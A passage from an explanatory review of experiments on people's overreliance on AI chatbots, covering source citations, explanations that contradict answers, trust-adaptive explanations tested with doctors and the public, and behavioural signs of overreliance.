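Most chatbots already explain their answers, so it is more practical to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus sources. Adding sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. Showing sources without the explanation would cut acceptance of wrong answers by a further 9 points, but people would also accept 6 or 7 points fewer right ones. With Theta, sources alone were slightly better overall. But if the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone.

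Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Those who clicked accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% among those who did not. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect who they were or how suspicious they already felt.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. That added credibility would be harmful when a source does not support the claim, as sometimes happened with the legal research tools.

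Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only 3 of the 12 wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show how often people would reject a right answer that did. People could face such answers in practice, because a chatbot can give a right answer with faulty reasoning, as in the example that placed Miami in California.

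### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

The remedies so far treat every user alike, although some trust an AI too much and others too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an assistant that responded to each person's current level of trust in it. Members of the public answered science questions with two options, and doctors read descriptions of patients and chose among four diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the correct answer after each one and then rated their trust in it from 0 to 10.

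The doctors' trust ratings were related to whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The assistant therefore gave reasons for its advice when trust was 4 or below, and reasons why the advice might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. The reported results cover only cases in which the person had initially disagreed with the AI:

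- At low trust, supporting reasons reduced rejection of right advice by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19%.
- At high trust, opposing reasons reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%.

Opposing reasons also reduced the sum of two error rates, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by 19–36%. General caution cannot explain this drop, because any increase in rejected right advice was smaller than the decrease in accepted wrong advice. Showing the same reasons all the time generally helped less, and in some cases made decisions worse.

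The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. Each group had 30 people. When trust was low, adaptive explanations reduced how often people rejected right advice from 65.1% to 44.4%. When trust was high, they reduced how often people accepted wrong advice from 56.4% to 42.4%. Accuracy across these cases rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

Making highly trusting people wait 10 seconds after they saw the advice reduced overreliance, which fits the idea that delay helps by giving people time to think. But showing distrustful people an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice did not help.

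The effects are large, but the evidence is thin. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and a few of them could account for many of the moments of very high or low trust. When the researchers averaged the results for each person, most of these comparisons had fewer than ten people in a group. The explanations may also have changed how much people trusted the AI, so people who reported high trust in one group may not be comparable with those who reported it in another.

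High trust can also be appropriate. If an AI is much more accurate than its user, giving that user reasons to doubt it could do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that a future system could respond to whether trust matches the AI's accuracy. That would require a good estimate of the accuracy, as confidence displays do.

An ordinary chatbot would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it without asking after every answer. The researchers tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and other features of the interaction, but their methods were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. An ordinary chatbot would have even less information to infer trust from, because its users rarely learn the correct answers.

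People's behaviour on screen might provide another signal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people working with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Those who let more of the errors into their work tended not to read the task carefully and to copy and paste often. An interface could intervene only when it detected these habits, but the researchers did not test whether this would reduce overreliance.
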